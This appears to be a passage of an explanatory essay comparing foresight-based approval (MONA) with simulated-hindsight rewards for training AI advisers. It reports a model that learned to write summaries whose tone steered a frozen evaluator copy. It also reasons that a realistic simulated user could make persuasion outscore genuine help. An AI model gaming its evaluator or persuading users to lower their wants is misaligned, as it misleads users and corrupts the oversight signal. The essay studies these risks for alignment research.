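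Under MONA, the overseer can also improve their forecasts by consulting a prediction market or commissioning research, as long as their approval does not depend on observing the action's outcome. For example, raters could see the company's accounts, but the reward could not use a second rating from the user after a year in the job.

### Whether simulated outcomes avoid the problem

Simulated hindsight rewards the policy based on simulated later consequences rather than real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that because these outcomes are simulated independently of the policy's answer, the policy cannot gain by distorting them. In the shop experiment, PPO training still reached a true utility of 0.12 when the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 when a much larger model did.

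Farquhar and colleagues tested a related shortcut in the loan experiment. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as approval. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The model gained reward by influencing these decisions, without altering the data that determined the right answer.

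The user in simulated hindsight is in the same position, because they read the advice before acting. The independence that Liang and colleagues rely on holds for facts the advice cannot change, such as a television's resolution or whether a company is solvent today, but not for outcomes the advice can change by influencing the user, such as how hard they work at the new job or how content they feel there. The evaluator in their method also remembers the conversation. If the assistant has said that everyone hates their first year, the evaluator may judge the advice less harshly after a miserable one.

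Their formulas treat the user's preferences as fixed, and in the shop the researchers set each customer's requirement in advance, so a model can't raise its reward by persuading people to want less. If a simulator scored the job example by the user's original preferences, helping with the search would earn 7 and persuasion 6. If the simulated user were realistic enough to change its mind and then report its own satisfaction, persuasion would earn 9.5, more than helping with the search.

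Farquhar and colleagues conclude that foresight, combined with other methods for catching single misleading answers, will be safer for future superhuman systems. For advice from present systems, the evidence for hindsight is stronger where the facts are already settled, because people in the shop study who used the hindsight-trained chatbot fared better on average than those who used the other chatbot. Neither group of researchers tested advice that could change what people want over months.

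A developer could get the same protection as the shop by recording what users want before the first conversation and judging later outcomes against that record. But this method judges advice by users' original preferences, so it has the flaw shown in Derek's case. If honest advice helped a user realise that they would rather have more time with their baby than a better job, the developer would count that as a failure.
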